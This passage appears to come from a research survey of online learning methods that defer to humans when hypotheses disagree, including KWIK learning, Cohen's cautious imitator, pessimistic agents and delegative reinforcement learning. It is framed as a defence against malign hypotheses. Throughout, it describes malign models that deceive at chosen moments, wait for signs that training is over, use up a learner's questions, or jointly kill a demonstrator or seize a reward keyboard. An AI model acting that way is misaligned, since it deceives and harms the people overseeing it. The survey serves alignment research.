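The true hypothesis is never wrong, so it always stays on the list, and any prediction the whole list shares is correct. Whenever the algorithm defers, at least two hypotheses disagree, so at least one is wrong and comes off the list. The list starts with |H| hypotheses and never has fewer than one, so the algorithm defers at most |H| − 1 times.

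This number can be modest. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a fight breaks out in a bar whenever a certain troublemaker is there without a certain peacemaker. With 20 patrons, a learner that memorized the outcome for every possible group might have to ask about all 1,048,576 of them. The enumeration algorithm defers at most 379 times, because there are only 380 ways to assign the two roles.

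### Trading deferrals for mistakes

A predictor that is allowed to make mistakes can learn much faster. A majority vote among the surviving hypotheses makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For 2^20 hypotheses, this is at most 20 mistakes, compared with up to 1,048,575 deferrals for the enumeration algorithm.

A KWIK learner may have to defer far more often than an ordinary predictor makes mistakes. Suppose each hypothesis is a function that equals 1 at a single point and 0 at the other 1,048,575. A predictor that guesses 0 until it finds the special point makes only one mistake. A KWIK learner can't guess, so it has to defer at every new point that might be the special one. If the adversary leaves the special point until last, the learner defers at all the others.

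*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that the limit of |H| − 1 deferrals is exact whenever every group of two or more hypotheses has an input on which one member disagrees with all the others. The adversary can then make each deferral eliminate only one hypothesis.

The same gap affects a predictor that considers every program. There can be up to 2^100 programs of at most 100 bits. If the honest program is one of them and the data are deterministic, a majority vote among these programs makes at most 100 mistakes, while the enumeration algorithm may defer up to about 10^30 times.

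Sayedi and colleagues also prove that a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1))

deferrals. For k = 1, the learner compares the size of the minority with √|H|. If the minority is smaller, it predicts with the majority, and otherwise it defers. Before the first mistake, every deferral removes at least √|H| hypotheses, whichever side was wrong, so there can be at most √|H| deferrals. A mistake means that a minority smaller than √|H| was right. Only that minority remains, and the enumeration algorithm can finish with fewer than √|H| further deferrals.

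| Mistakes allowed | Limit on deferrals for 2^20 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare the trade-off between mistakes and "I don't know" answers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. A mistake corresponds to a broken egg, and someone who can break more eggs needs fewer drops. Unlike a KWIK learner, their learner sees the true output after every prediction.

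Allowing one mistake cuts the limit by a factor of about 500. But a malign hypothesis may need only one false forecast to cause harm, and if malign hypotheses are the majority, they can determine when the mistake happens.

### Choosing what to ask and when

As long as the honest hypothesis stays on the list, the enumeration algorithm makes only predictions that the honest hypothesis shares. Malign hypotheses can't change these predictions, however many there are, but they can make the learner ask a question. In *active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano considers a predictor that gives equal weight to an honest model and an adversarial simulation. The simulation may differ from the honest model only in a few strategically chosen situations, but the first human answer in any of them eliminates it.

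*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes KWIK learning as a partial solution to the broader problem of recognizing when past data do not settle a new case. It retells a story about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network learned to judge brightness instead, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days. A KWIK learner that considered both tank type and brightness as hypotheses would ask for help with a bright picture of an American tank.

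Christiano wanted the predictor to help choose the most informative questions, since people have time to answer only a few. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor pointed out that a malign hypothesis might exploit this by deliberately disagreeing about a strange question that does harm when a person reads it. Taylor proposed taking questions in the order they arise and asking the human only those on which the predictors disagree. A malign predictor could then wait for a question that served its purpose, but it could not invent one.

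A malign predictor could still disagree at a moment when stopping to ask is dangerous. Taylor suggested searching in advance for disagreements on questions likely to come up later. The search would have to be weak and could not examine the predictors' internal workings, because a powerful search might find questions that a malign predictor wanted people to see.

Christiano's *learning with catastrophes*, published in May 2016, deals with agents that have no time to ask once they are operating, such as a car that must never hit a pedestrian at 65 miles per hour in a residential area. Before each run, the agent's designers can show a judge records of simulated behavior, and the judge marks the catastrophic ones. With unlimited access to the judge, the designers could test the agent in every possible environment, retrain it on each catastrophe they found, and repeat until none remained. That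 search would take exponential time, so Christiano suggested training an adversary to find situations where the agent fails. An agent that misbehaves only in response to a rare signal would still pass unless the adversary found that signal.

### Using up questions one hypothesis at a time

A single malign hypothesis can make the enumeration algorithm ask at most one extra question, but a large number of them could make it ask indefinitely. Christiano gave an example of this in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about a learner that weights its hypotheses by probability.

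Suppose there are N hypotheses about a person, only one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action and the correct one implies a different action. On each of the other decisions, a different bad hypothesis gives the wrong answer and all the rest give the right one. The learner always sees one hypothesis that differs from the rest and can't tell when that one is correct, so it has to ask about every decision. A majority vote would be wrong only once, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. This has the same structure as the functions with one special point, with moments in time as the points.

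N could be huge. Christiano would not be surprised if the correct model were a trillion bits long and an effective malign model were only 100 bits shorter. Adding arbitrary bits to the malign model would then produce about 2^100 variants no longer than the correct model. If each variant led to one question, people would have to answer about 10^30 questions.

Michael Cohen doubted that malign models would take turns like this. Some moments are much better than others for deception, so many models would choose the same ones, and a single answer would eliminate all of them. Using up the learner's questions helps the malign models that remain, but not the ones eliminated. Christiano replied that competent models would avoid moments that many others would choose. If people can answer only a billion questions and there are two billion malign models, some of the two billion best opportunities must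 have at most an even chance of a question. Cohen answered that the learner asks because a model has already chosen to disagree, so a model cannot count on finding a moment without a question.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a rule that needs fewer questions. It assumes that malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most m and that the correct hypothesis has a weight of at least w. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below w. For a yes-or-no question, it adds up the prior weight of the remaining hypotheses on each side. It answers if one side leads by more than m or if all the remaining hypotheses agree, and asks otherwise. When the lead exceeds m, the same side would win without the malign hypotheses.

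While the surviving weight is much larger than m, each question removes about half of it, so this stage takes about log₂(1/m) questions. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight w or more, so the second stage can take roughly m/w questions. If m is 2^(−10) and w is 2^(−30), the first stage takes about ten questions and the second can take about a million. The rule lets benign hypotheses make mistakes and assumes that those mistakes are safe.

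Christiano accepted the calculation for deterministic humans but thought m/w might well be 2^100 or more. A penalty on time or memory is supposed to reduce this ratio, so deferral may be practical only if one of those penalties works.

### Noise and a missing true hypothesis

When outputs are random, one observation rarely eliminates a hypothesis. To estimate a coin's chance of landing heads to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, the algorithm that Li and colleagues describe defers (1/2ε²) × ln(2/δ) times. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 265 deferrals.

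Their method for choosing between two hypotheses adds up each one's squared errors on the inputs where the two probabilities differ by more than ε. It may need (8/ε²) × ln(3/δ) deferrals, or about 4,600 for the same values, whereas one would be enough without noise. A malign hypothesis could therefore cause thousands of deferrals before the learner drops it.

A malign hypothesis can also influence predictions without making the learner defer, because the learner treats differences smaller than ε as agreement. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a person would take some disastrous action with a probability of one in a million. The malign hypothesis can put the probability at just under 1%. If the learner averages this with the correct prediction and samples its actions from the result, it takes the action about 5,000 times as often as the person would. Setting ε to one in a million would largely prevent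 this, but even the coin algorithm would then need about 2.6 trillion deferrals.

The guarantee of accuracy fails without realizability, that is, when the true function is missing from H. The enumeration algorithm may then eliminate every hypothesis, which at least reveals the problem. The outcome can be worse if H contains a malign hypothesis. Suppose H holds a thousand benign approximations, each wrong on some inputs, and one malign hypothesis that predicts perfectly until it starts to deceive. Each deferral removes some approximations and keeps the malign hypothesis. Once it is the only one left, the learner follows all its predictions. A KWIK learner gets no feedback after a prediction, so it would never discover the deception.

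Li and colleagues left open the problem of how to learn when the true hypothesis is missing. Taylor and colleagues point to a 2011 extension by Szita and Szepesvári that handles some such cases, but the number of questions the learner asks can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when every hypothesis is a simple linear function.

In a 2016 talk, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor noted that the real universe won't be among a learner's hypotheses, because they have to fit inside the learner. Taylor was exploring a weaker assumption, that there is some good prior P and the learner's own prior Q gives every function at least 1/k of the weight that P gives it. If k is 1,000, Q could be 99.9% malign as long as the remaining 0.1% matched P. Early results suggested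 that a learner could sometimes do well and avoid catastrophe under this assumption, but the work was unfinished.

### Hypotheses that predict only part of what happens

A hypothesis can also be true without predicting everything. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that give a set of possible outcomes for each input. For example, a hypothesis can give limits on a car's acceleration without predicting what the driver will do, so it can be true even if the learner has no correct model of the driver.

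Like each hypothesis, the learner predicts a set of outcomes. Its prediction is correct if the set contains the observed outcome and no outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. Listing every outcome amounts to saying "I don't know", and it counts as a mistake whenever the true hypothesis rules any of them out.

Kosoy proves that, with finitely many possible outcomes, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly like √N, or equals N, depending on the class of hypotheses. For a finite class H, the number is at most |H| − 1. This bound cannot always be lowered to about log₂|H|, the limit for majority voting.

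Kosoy's example has n hypotheses about outcomes that are either 0 or 1. Hypothesis k requires the outcome at input k to be 1 and allows both outcomes at every other input. If the learner predicts only 1 at input k and sees a 0, it makes a mistake and eliminates just one hypothesis. If it allows both outcomes and sees a 1, it may have been too cautious, but the learner can't tell from this observation, so an adversary can present the same input again. Over n² rounds, the adversary can force n − 1 mistakes.

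A weighted vote does better when the class is large and the number of rounds is limited. Its limit grows as √(N × log₂|H|), which is about 450 for 2^20 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The vote gives more weight to hypotheses that imply the learner has often been too cautious.

Later work covers learners that must give a single answer when several are acceptable. This resembles imitating a person, because the person gives one good answer without listing the others. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares learners that see all the acceptable answers with learners that see only one. It also distinguishes learners that find out whether their own answer was acceptable from those that don't. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) gives an algorithm that limits the total number of mistakes even when the learner never finds out which of its answers were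 wrong.

Kosoy's results still require the class to contain a true hypothesis, though that hypothesis may leave much of the world unpredicted. Preliminary attempts to remove this requirement suggested that the classical methods do not work without it.

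## A Bayesian imitator that acts only where its leading models agree

A KWIK learner ignores small differences between its hypotheses' probabilities, so a malign hypothesis can make a disastrous action much more likely without triggering a question. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that avoids this problem. It learns from a human demonstrator and gradually takes over the demonstrator's job. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the demonstrator assigns to that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead. The method allows for a demonstrator who behaves randomly and an environment that never restarts.

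### How the imitator chooses an action

Each model π gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take, given the history h so far. It starts with a prior weight w(π), and its posterior weight is proportional to

w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ),

where the product runs over the steps k at which the demonstrator chose the action, aₖ is that action and hₖ is the history before it. Steps at which the imitator acted alone don't change the weights, because its own actions are not evidence about the demonstrator.

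The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. The nth model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n models. A smaller α admits more models. The nth model has at most 1/n of that combined weight, so the top set never holds more than 1/α models.

The imitator takes action a by itself with probability

min π(a | h), over the models π in the top set.

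These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The shortfall, θ, is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose instead. The idea of using the minimum came from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, a reinforcement learner that plans for the worst case among its leading models.

Suppose there are three models and two actions.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of left | Probability of right |
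|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If α is 0.1, model C is left out of the top set because its weight is below the required 0.1. The lowest probabilities that A and B give are 0.8 for left and 0.1 for right, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. If α is 0.01, C joins the top set. The imitator then goes left by itself with probability 0.3, goes right by itself with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.6.

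If C is the true model, the demonstrator goes left 30% of the time. With α at 0.1, the total probability of going left, including the times when the demonstrator chooses, is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 83%. With α at 0.01, it is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 48%. If the imitator asks and the demonstrator goes right, the weights become about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, which puts C in the top set for either value of α.

### What the theorems guarantee

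Let w be the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of actions. The first theorem limits how often the imitator asks:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12),

where E denotes an expected value, the sum runs over all time steps t, and θₜ is the probability of asking at step t.

Because the sum of cubes is finite, questions become rarer, though they may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and infinitely many over all time. The proof first bounds the squared disagreement among the leading models at steps where the imitator sees the demonstrator's action. The imitator sees that action only with probability θₜ, which supplies the third factor of θₜ in the cube.

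With two actions, w = 10^(−3) and α = 10^(−5), the bound S is about 4.8 × 10^19. The expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3) × S^(1/3), which is less than t only when t is greater than S. At one action per second, the imitator could therefore ask at every step for about 1.5 trillion years without violating the theorem.

By the second theorem, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% for these values. When the demonstrator follows the true model, the expected value of 1 divided by that model's posterior weight never increases. This quantity starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever rises above 1/α is at most α/w. If it never does, the true model's posterior weight stays at or above α, which is enough to keep it in the top set.

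As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take an action by itself. Asking the demonstrator adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability of that action, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times that probability. Suppose the demonstrator would take a disastrous action one time in a million. In the KWIK example, a malign hypothesis raised that figure about 5,000-fold. With an imitator that asks 10% of the time, the figure can rise to at most 1.1 in a million.

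These factors multiply over many steps. A third theorem combines them with the limit on questions to show that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, except for the chance of at most α/w that the true model leaves the top set. But the bound shrinks very slowly, roughly as the inverse cube of a logarithm. With the same values and 1,000 steps, it is uninformative unless the demonstrator would cause the event with a probability below one in 10^158,000,000. For runs this short, a simpler bound is better. Each step can at most double an event's probability, so 1,000 steps can raise it by a factor of at most 2^1,000, or about 10^301.

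The third theorem also requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. Michael Cohen presented the paper in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Vanessa Kosoy noted in the comments that a person taking an action and a computer taking it are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

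### The travel agency experiment

In practice the imitator may ask far less often than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simulated travel agent with three clients who ask for restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 of these probabilities, so the imitator has 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations become much more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own.

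With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client quit. On most steps nobody wants a recommendation and every model does nothing, so the imitator doesn't need to ask. About 12,300 steps in each run include a request, and the imitator asked on about 4% of those. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this experiment is about 2 × 10^50.

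A rough calculation explains the small number. A wrong model drops out once its weight falls to about 10^(−14) of the leading model's, which takes 46.5 bits of evidence. Each answer provides, on average, a third of a bit of evidence for distinguishing a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3. The imitator therefore needs about 140 questions per client, or 420 for all three, plus some more because of random variation. Halving α would require one more bit, or about nine more questions in total, but would multiply the theorem's bound by eight.

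The results also show how cautious the rule is. At step 1,000 of one run, the most probable model assigned a probability of 2/9 to one recommendation for the second client. Another model, with about a four-millionth of the top model's weight, assigned it 1/9, so the imitator used 1/9.

None of the models in this experiment is malign. A wrong model here gives wrong probabilities whenever its client makes a request, so each answer is evidence against many wrong models at once. Malign models can agree with the true one until a strategically chosen moment, so with them the number of questions may be much closer to the worst case.

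### The price of a malign advantage

As with the KWIK enumeration algorithm, malign models can make the imitator ask but can't make it act against the true model, provided that the true model is among those it consults. For that, the true model must be in the imitator's model class and have a weight greater than α.

Suppose malign models together start with 2^k times the weight of the true model and make the same predictions until they begin to deceive. Data from before the deception cannot change these odds, so the true model's share of the posterior stays at or below about 2^(−k). To keep the true model in the top set reliably, α must be even smaller. Each time k increases by 1, the largest safe α halves. In the table, w is 2^(−k), α is w/100, and there are two actions.

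| Malign advantage k | Bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities | Most models the top set can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 5 × 10^19 | about 100,000 |
| 20 bits | 6 × 10^31 | about 100 million |
| 30 bits | 6 × 10^43 | about 100 billion |
| 100 bits | 10^128 | about 10^32 |

The bound grows as 2^(4k), because it contains the cube of 1/α and another factor of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it. In Paul Christiano's example, N hypotheses take turns disagreeing, and any safe learner must ask roughly N questions. Some exponential growth in k is therefore unavoidable in the worst case without further assumptions.

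As the last column shows, the imitator also has to compute the predictions of every model in the top set at each step. Christiano suspected that efficient learning algorithms will run one hypothesis most of the time. If so, checking many others could take too much computation for this kind of safety to be practical.

The other condition, that the true model is in the class, is easier to meet when modeling a person than when modeling a universe. Cohen pointed out that the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator, so it doesn't need to model a world that includes itself. The class might consist of all programs that run in linear time, which would make the imitator computable. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a forum post from May 2021, observes that people are essentially linear-time algorithms, since a brain has roughly the same amount of processing for each output. A class of all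 linear-time programs therefore also includes malign agents with humanlike intelligence.

Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think a close approximation in the model class would plausibly be enough if it also made bad events unlikely, but they have not proved this. If none of the leading models is accurate, the imitator may take an action that all of them allow but the demonstrator would never take.

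### How much weight the true model would have

Cohen published the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* in February 2021. Inner alignment is the problem of keeping a learning process from producing a model that pursues goals of its own. Cohen acknowledges that eliminating such models in practice may still be difficult.

Christiano's first concern was that the true model's prior weight, w, was probably below 2^(−10^14). The number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w, so a weight that small would make the method hopeless. Cohen replied that almost all of this disadvantage should disappear quickly. If the imitator first observes a particular paragraph of text, at least half of the models that started ahead of the true one will have predicted something else. As long as later observations do the same, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

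The paper proposes using this effect for pre-training, in which the demonstrator chooses the first N actions and the posterior after those actions becomes the new prior. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000), malign models have a 30-bit advantage over it, and each of the demonstrator's actions doubles the true model's weight. After about 970 actions, its weight is 2^(−30), and the factor of 2^(4,000) in the theorem's bound has shrunk to 2^120. More pre-training of the same kind doesn't remove the last 30 bits, because the remaining malign models also predict the demonstrator correctly.

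Christiano accepted that the number of questions would grow logarithmically for a while. But he wanted a proof that covered this informal step, because the safety of the method would depend on it as much as on the theorem. Cohen agreed that the step mattered, but feared that any formal version would just restate his argument in mathematical notation and call it an assumption. They disagreed mainly about how large the ratio of the malign models' weight to the true model's weight would be after the period of fast learning.

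Cohen's best guess was that k is negative. He and Christiano disagreed here, as they had in the debate about runtime penalties, over whether the part of a malign model that does the predicting would be a shorter program by itself. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, the simplest model would be safe and nobody would need the imitator. Cohen agreed, and said he worked on the problem in case his main view was wrong.

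He has continued to defend that view. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced program trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six opposing arguments, including Christiano's 2016 argument about malign hypotheses.

If k is positive, it could easily be large enough to matter. Christiano suggested that the true model might be a trillion bits long. The shortest honest and malign models would then have to match in length to within one part in ten billion for k to stay below 100 bits. Christiano found such a close match surprising unless a model's skills and values were stored separately, which would let the two models share nearly all their code.

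Cohen added that a large k does not necessarily mean many questions. One question can expose a single malign model with a million times the true model's weight, as long as α is small enough to keep the true model in the top set. The imitator needs exponentially many questions only if exponentially many malign models deceive at different times. Christiano expected this, but Cohen doubted it.

### Changing the prior to reduce the ratio

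Kosoy proposed reducing k by changing the prior so that malign hypotheses no longer save bits in the rule that converts a simulated world into the learner's observations. Kosoy's prior draws the world from the Solomonoff prior and converts its output into observations using a randomly chosen finite-state machine, a simple computer with a fixed number of internal states. This machine is usually large, so honest hypotheses can have a complicated conversion rule without each bit of it lowering their prior probability.

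Christiano had a similar worry about a giant universe that runs every possible computation and leaves the conversion rule to pick out a useful one. Kosoy estimated that if the random machine has m states, the chance that it picks out a particular n-bit program is roughly m^(−n). For a large machine, this is much less than the 2^(−n) that the program would get in the ordinary prior, so hiding a program in the conversion rule wouldn't make it more probable.

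They still disagreed about other weaknesses in the prior. Christiano expected attackers to exploit any that the designer missed. Kosoy thought many biases would be harmless, because agents who evolve in universes favored by a bias would tend to share it and aim at other universes like their own. Christiano preferred to make the learner as good at reasoning as the attackers, so that if they realized that certain decisions matter more and concentrated on those, the learner would realize this too and adjust its own weights.

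### Malign models that all deceive at once

Evan Hubinger asked whether malign models could cooperate by imitating the true model perfectly until the true model dropped out of the top set, then all deceiving at once. Cohen answered that a small enough α prevents this. The expected value of 1 divided by the true model's weight never increases, so good behavior by the other models cannot be expected to push the true model out.

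Another commenter gave an example of what happens when α is too large. Ten billion models have equal weight, and each pursues a different goal. The demonstrator will smash the computer with a hammer if it misbehaves, so every malign model predicts normal behavior until the demonstrator is distracted, and then predicts an action that kills the demonstrator.

With equal weights, the nth model has 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. If α is 10^(−4), the top set holds only 10,000 of the ten billion models, and the imitator's tie-breaking rule determines which ones. The true model has about a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If it is missing, all the leading models agree and the imitator kills the demonstrator without asking. If α is 10^(−11), the top set includes every model, so the true model's disagreement prevents the killing.

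After the killing, the imitator's questions get no reply, and the commenter assumed that it would treat each silence as the demonstrator choosing to do nothing. On that assumption, it eliminates the models that predicted anything else and learns to do nothing. Formally, it has successfully imitated the demonstrator, because being killed at that moment apparently counts as having always been part of the demonstrator's policy. The theorems compare the imitator with a fixed policy and don't distinguish a living demonstrator from a dead one.

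One commenter noted that the method does not protect against a hypothesis that does harm through the physical side effects of running it, rather than through its predictions. The commenter suggested homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, and Cohen agreed that the gap was worth noting.

### From an ideal imitator to neural networks

Hubinger at first thought Cohen had assumed the problem away by starting with a perfect Bayesian learner. He withdrew the objection when Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian update represents the training process, which can select a malign model just as training a neural network can. But Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the differences between gradient descent and Bayesian updating. Gradient descent usually produces one network, much like a search for the single most probable model, and nobody knows how to make it produce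 all the leading candidates.

Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agreed. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, especially large ones, so they might all be malign. A third commenter shared this worry but thought that using a group of networks was still safer than trusting a single model. Cohen conceded the point about shared errors and wrote, "I only claim to solve the inner alignment problem in theory."

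The approach has some practical support. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator handed control to the demonstrator when a group of networks disagreed enough, or when its chosen action was too far from the demonstrator's. This method made the imitator more robust, but the environment could restart and the setup gave the networks no incentive to deceive.

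Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognize its own uncertainty in a huge number of artificial environments. It would get a small positive score for an accurate prediction, zero for asking, and a negative score for assigning any outcome a probability much higher than the true one. Hubinger objected that a capable network might behave well until it saw some sign that training was over, such as the news that someone had factored a famous 2,048-bit number. Kosoy answered that if the real world resembled a random draw from the training environments, the network would see no such sign. Hubinger doubted that a network trained without real data could compete with one trained on it. The two traced much of their disagreement to realizability.

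### Whether imitation is useful enough

An imitator of a person can't do much better than that person. One commenter argued that if other methods produced superhuman systems, developers would have a strong incentive to abandon imitation. The usual reply is to imitate people who have help. In Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, a system learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of an earlier version of it, and the process repeats. Cohen thought his bounds would carry over from one round to the next but grow each time.

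Christiano was interested in large groups of imitated people working together. If N of them each contribute to an answer, the imitator must not raise each one's chance of causing a catastrophe by more than about one part in N, or the increases add up to a serious risk. Christiano expected the number of questions needed to grow at least in proportion to N. Cohen doubted that it could grow more slowly, and he had not proved that any number of questions would be enough. The closest bound he had shown allowed an increase by a factor of about 40 and also depended on the true model's prior weight. He was 75% confident that this was a limitation of the proof and that the algorithm performs better.

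The imitator might also serve as a restraint on a more capable system. Developers often train language models to earn reward while penalizing them for straying from a base model that only predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that this restraint becomes unreliable if the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. Such an imitator averages over its hypotheses, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives one of them a probability of 1%, an agent can take that action for a penalty of only about 6.6 bits.

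They propose using the cautious imitator as the base instead. If the true model is in the top set and gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action by itself, and an agent's penalty for taking it is infinite. The agent can still look for rewarding behavior among actions that all the leading models allow. But computing the exact imitator is infeasible, so developers would have to approximate it, and the theorems don't cover approximations.

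## Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis and asking for help

The cautious imitator consults every leading hypothesis before acting. The same principle can also restrain a learner that seeks reward, screen another system's actions, or combine several models into one. Researchers designed these methods mainly to prevent irreversible damage or to limit the harm one bad model can do. None of the papers is about Christiano's simulated agents, but most of their theorems hold no matter how the wrong hypotheses err, so they also apply to hypotheses that deceive on purpose.

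### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learner with a human mentor. At each step, the learner adds its world-models to a set, most probable first, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It scores each plan by the lowest reward that any model in the set predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score.

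The agent decides whether to ask for help by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior and calculating what the mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor act if that amount exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In an invented example, model A has 60% of the posterior, model B has 40%, and the agent consults both.

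| Plan | Reward under A | Reward under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Stay put | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent prefers the detour. Suppose the mentor always takes the usual route and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the agent draws A, the mentor's advantage is 0.4, which exceeds the margin a fifth of the time. The agent therefore asks 12% of the time overall.

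If B is malign, it has steered the agent away from the better route just by predicting trouble there. B loses weight only when somebody takes that route and no trouble follows. Asking for help matters because the mentor then takes the usual route, which tests B's prediction.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. The proofs assume realizability for both the environment and the mentor, and they don't establish how long learning takes.

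The guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who starts from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that has already ruined everything can therefore match a mentor placed in that same situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note this weakness of such guarantees in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A separate theorem, about events that have never happened, provides the protection against ruin.

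Let E be such an event, and let μ be the true world-model. The agent's hypotheses also include an alarmist copy of μ, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. While E has not happened, no observation can separate the two models. If the alarmist copy is among the models the agent consults, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or asks. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

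1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model and c is the alarmist copy's prior weight as a fraction of w(μ). Suppose w(μ) is 10^(−3) and the copy is 20 bits longer, so that c is about a millionth. For a 99% guarantee, β must be within about 10^(−11) of 1.

The designers never have to describe the event E, which only has to be simple enough to compute. But the same reasoning applies to harmless events that have never happened, so a very pessimistic agent avoids novelty in general. The guarantee depends on false alarms, and the agent cannot keep only the useful ones.

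Cohen and Hutter come closest to discussing malign hypotheses in an appendix, where they consider a world-model much like BoMAI's memory-cell model, in which reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard. If the agent also consults a model in which reward reflects the operators' satisfaction, it assigns a low value to any plan to seize the keyboard. They offer this only as an informal reason for pessimism.

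### Leaving doubtful actions to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies traps, situations from which no later action can recover the lost reward. In the simplest case, one of two actions earns a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. A learner that doesn't know which is which cannot safely find out by itself.

Kosoy's learner can delegate an action to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and, in every state, takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε. Each of the learner's N hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor, and the learner discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. The learner periodically draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the plan that is best under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action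 under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the learner takes the action, which is safe because the advisor never takes unsafe ones. Otherwise it delegates.

Unlike the pessimistic agent, this learner has a bound on how much reward it loses. With loss measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound shrinks as the fourth root of 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later reward. If the learner plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The learner can approach the best possible reward even if the advisor takes an optimal action only occasionally.

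A malign hypothesis can force a delegation by implying that the advisor would never take a certain good action. But if the advisor takes that action with a probability of at least 1%, about 100 delegations in that state are enough, on average, to refute the hypothesis.

A large number of hypotheses, N, is more of a problem. The planning horizon needed to keep the loss small grows roughly as N⁶, so doubling N makes it 64 times longer. Kosoy gives all N hypotheses equal prior weight. If malign hypotheses instead started 30 bits ahead of the true one, η would have to be below about a billionth to keep the true one from being discarded at once, and the limit on delegations grows in proportion to 1/η.

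### A bound on the probability of harm

A cautious learner can also filter another agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members' theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct one.

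If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually dominates the posterior. From some point on, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm, though the theorem doesn't establish when that point comes.

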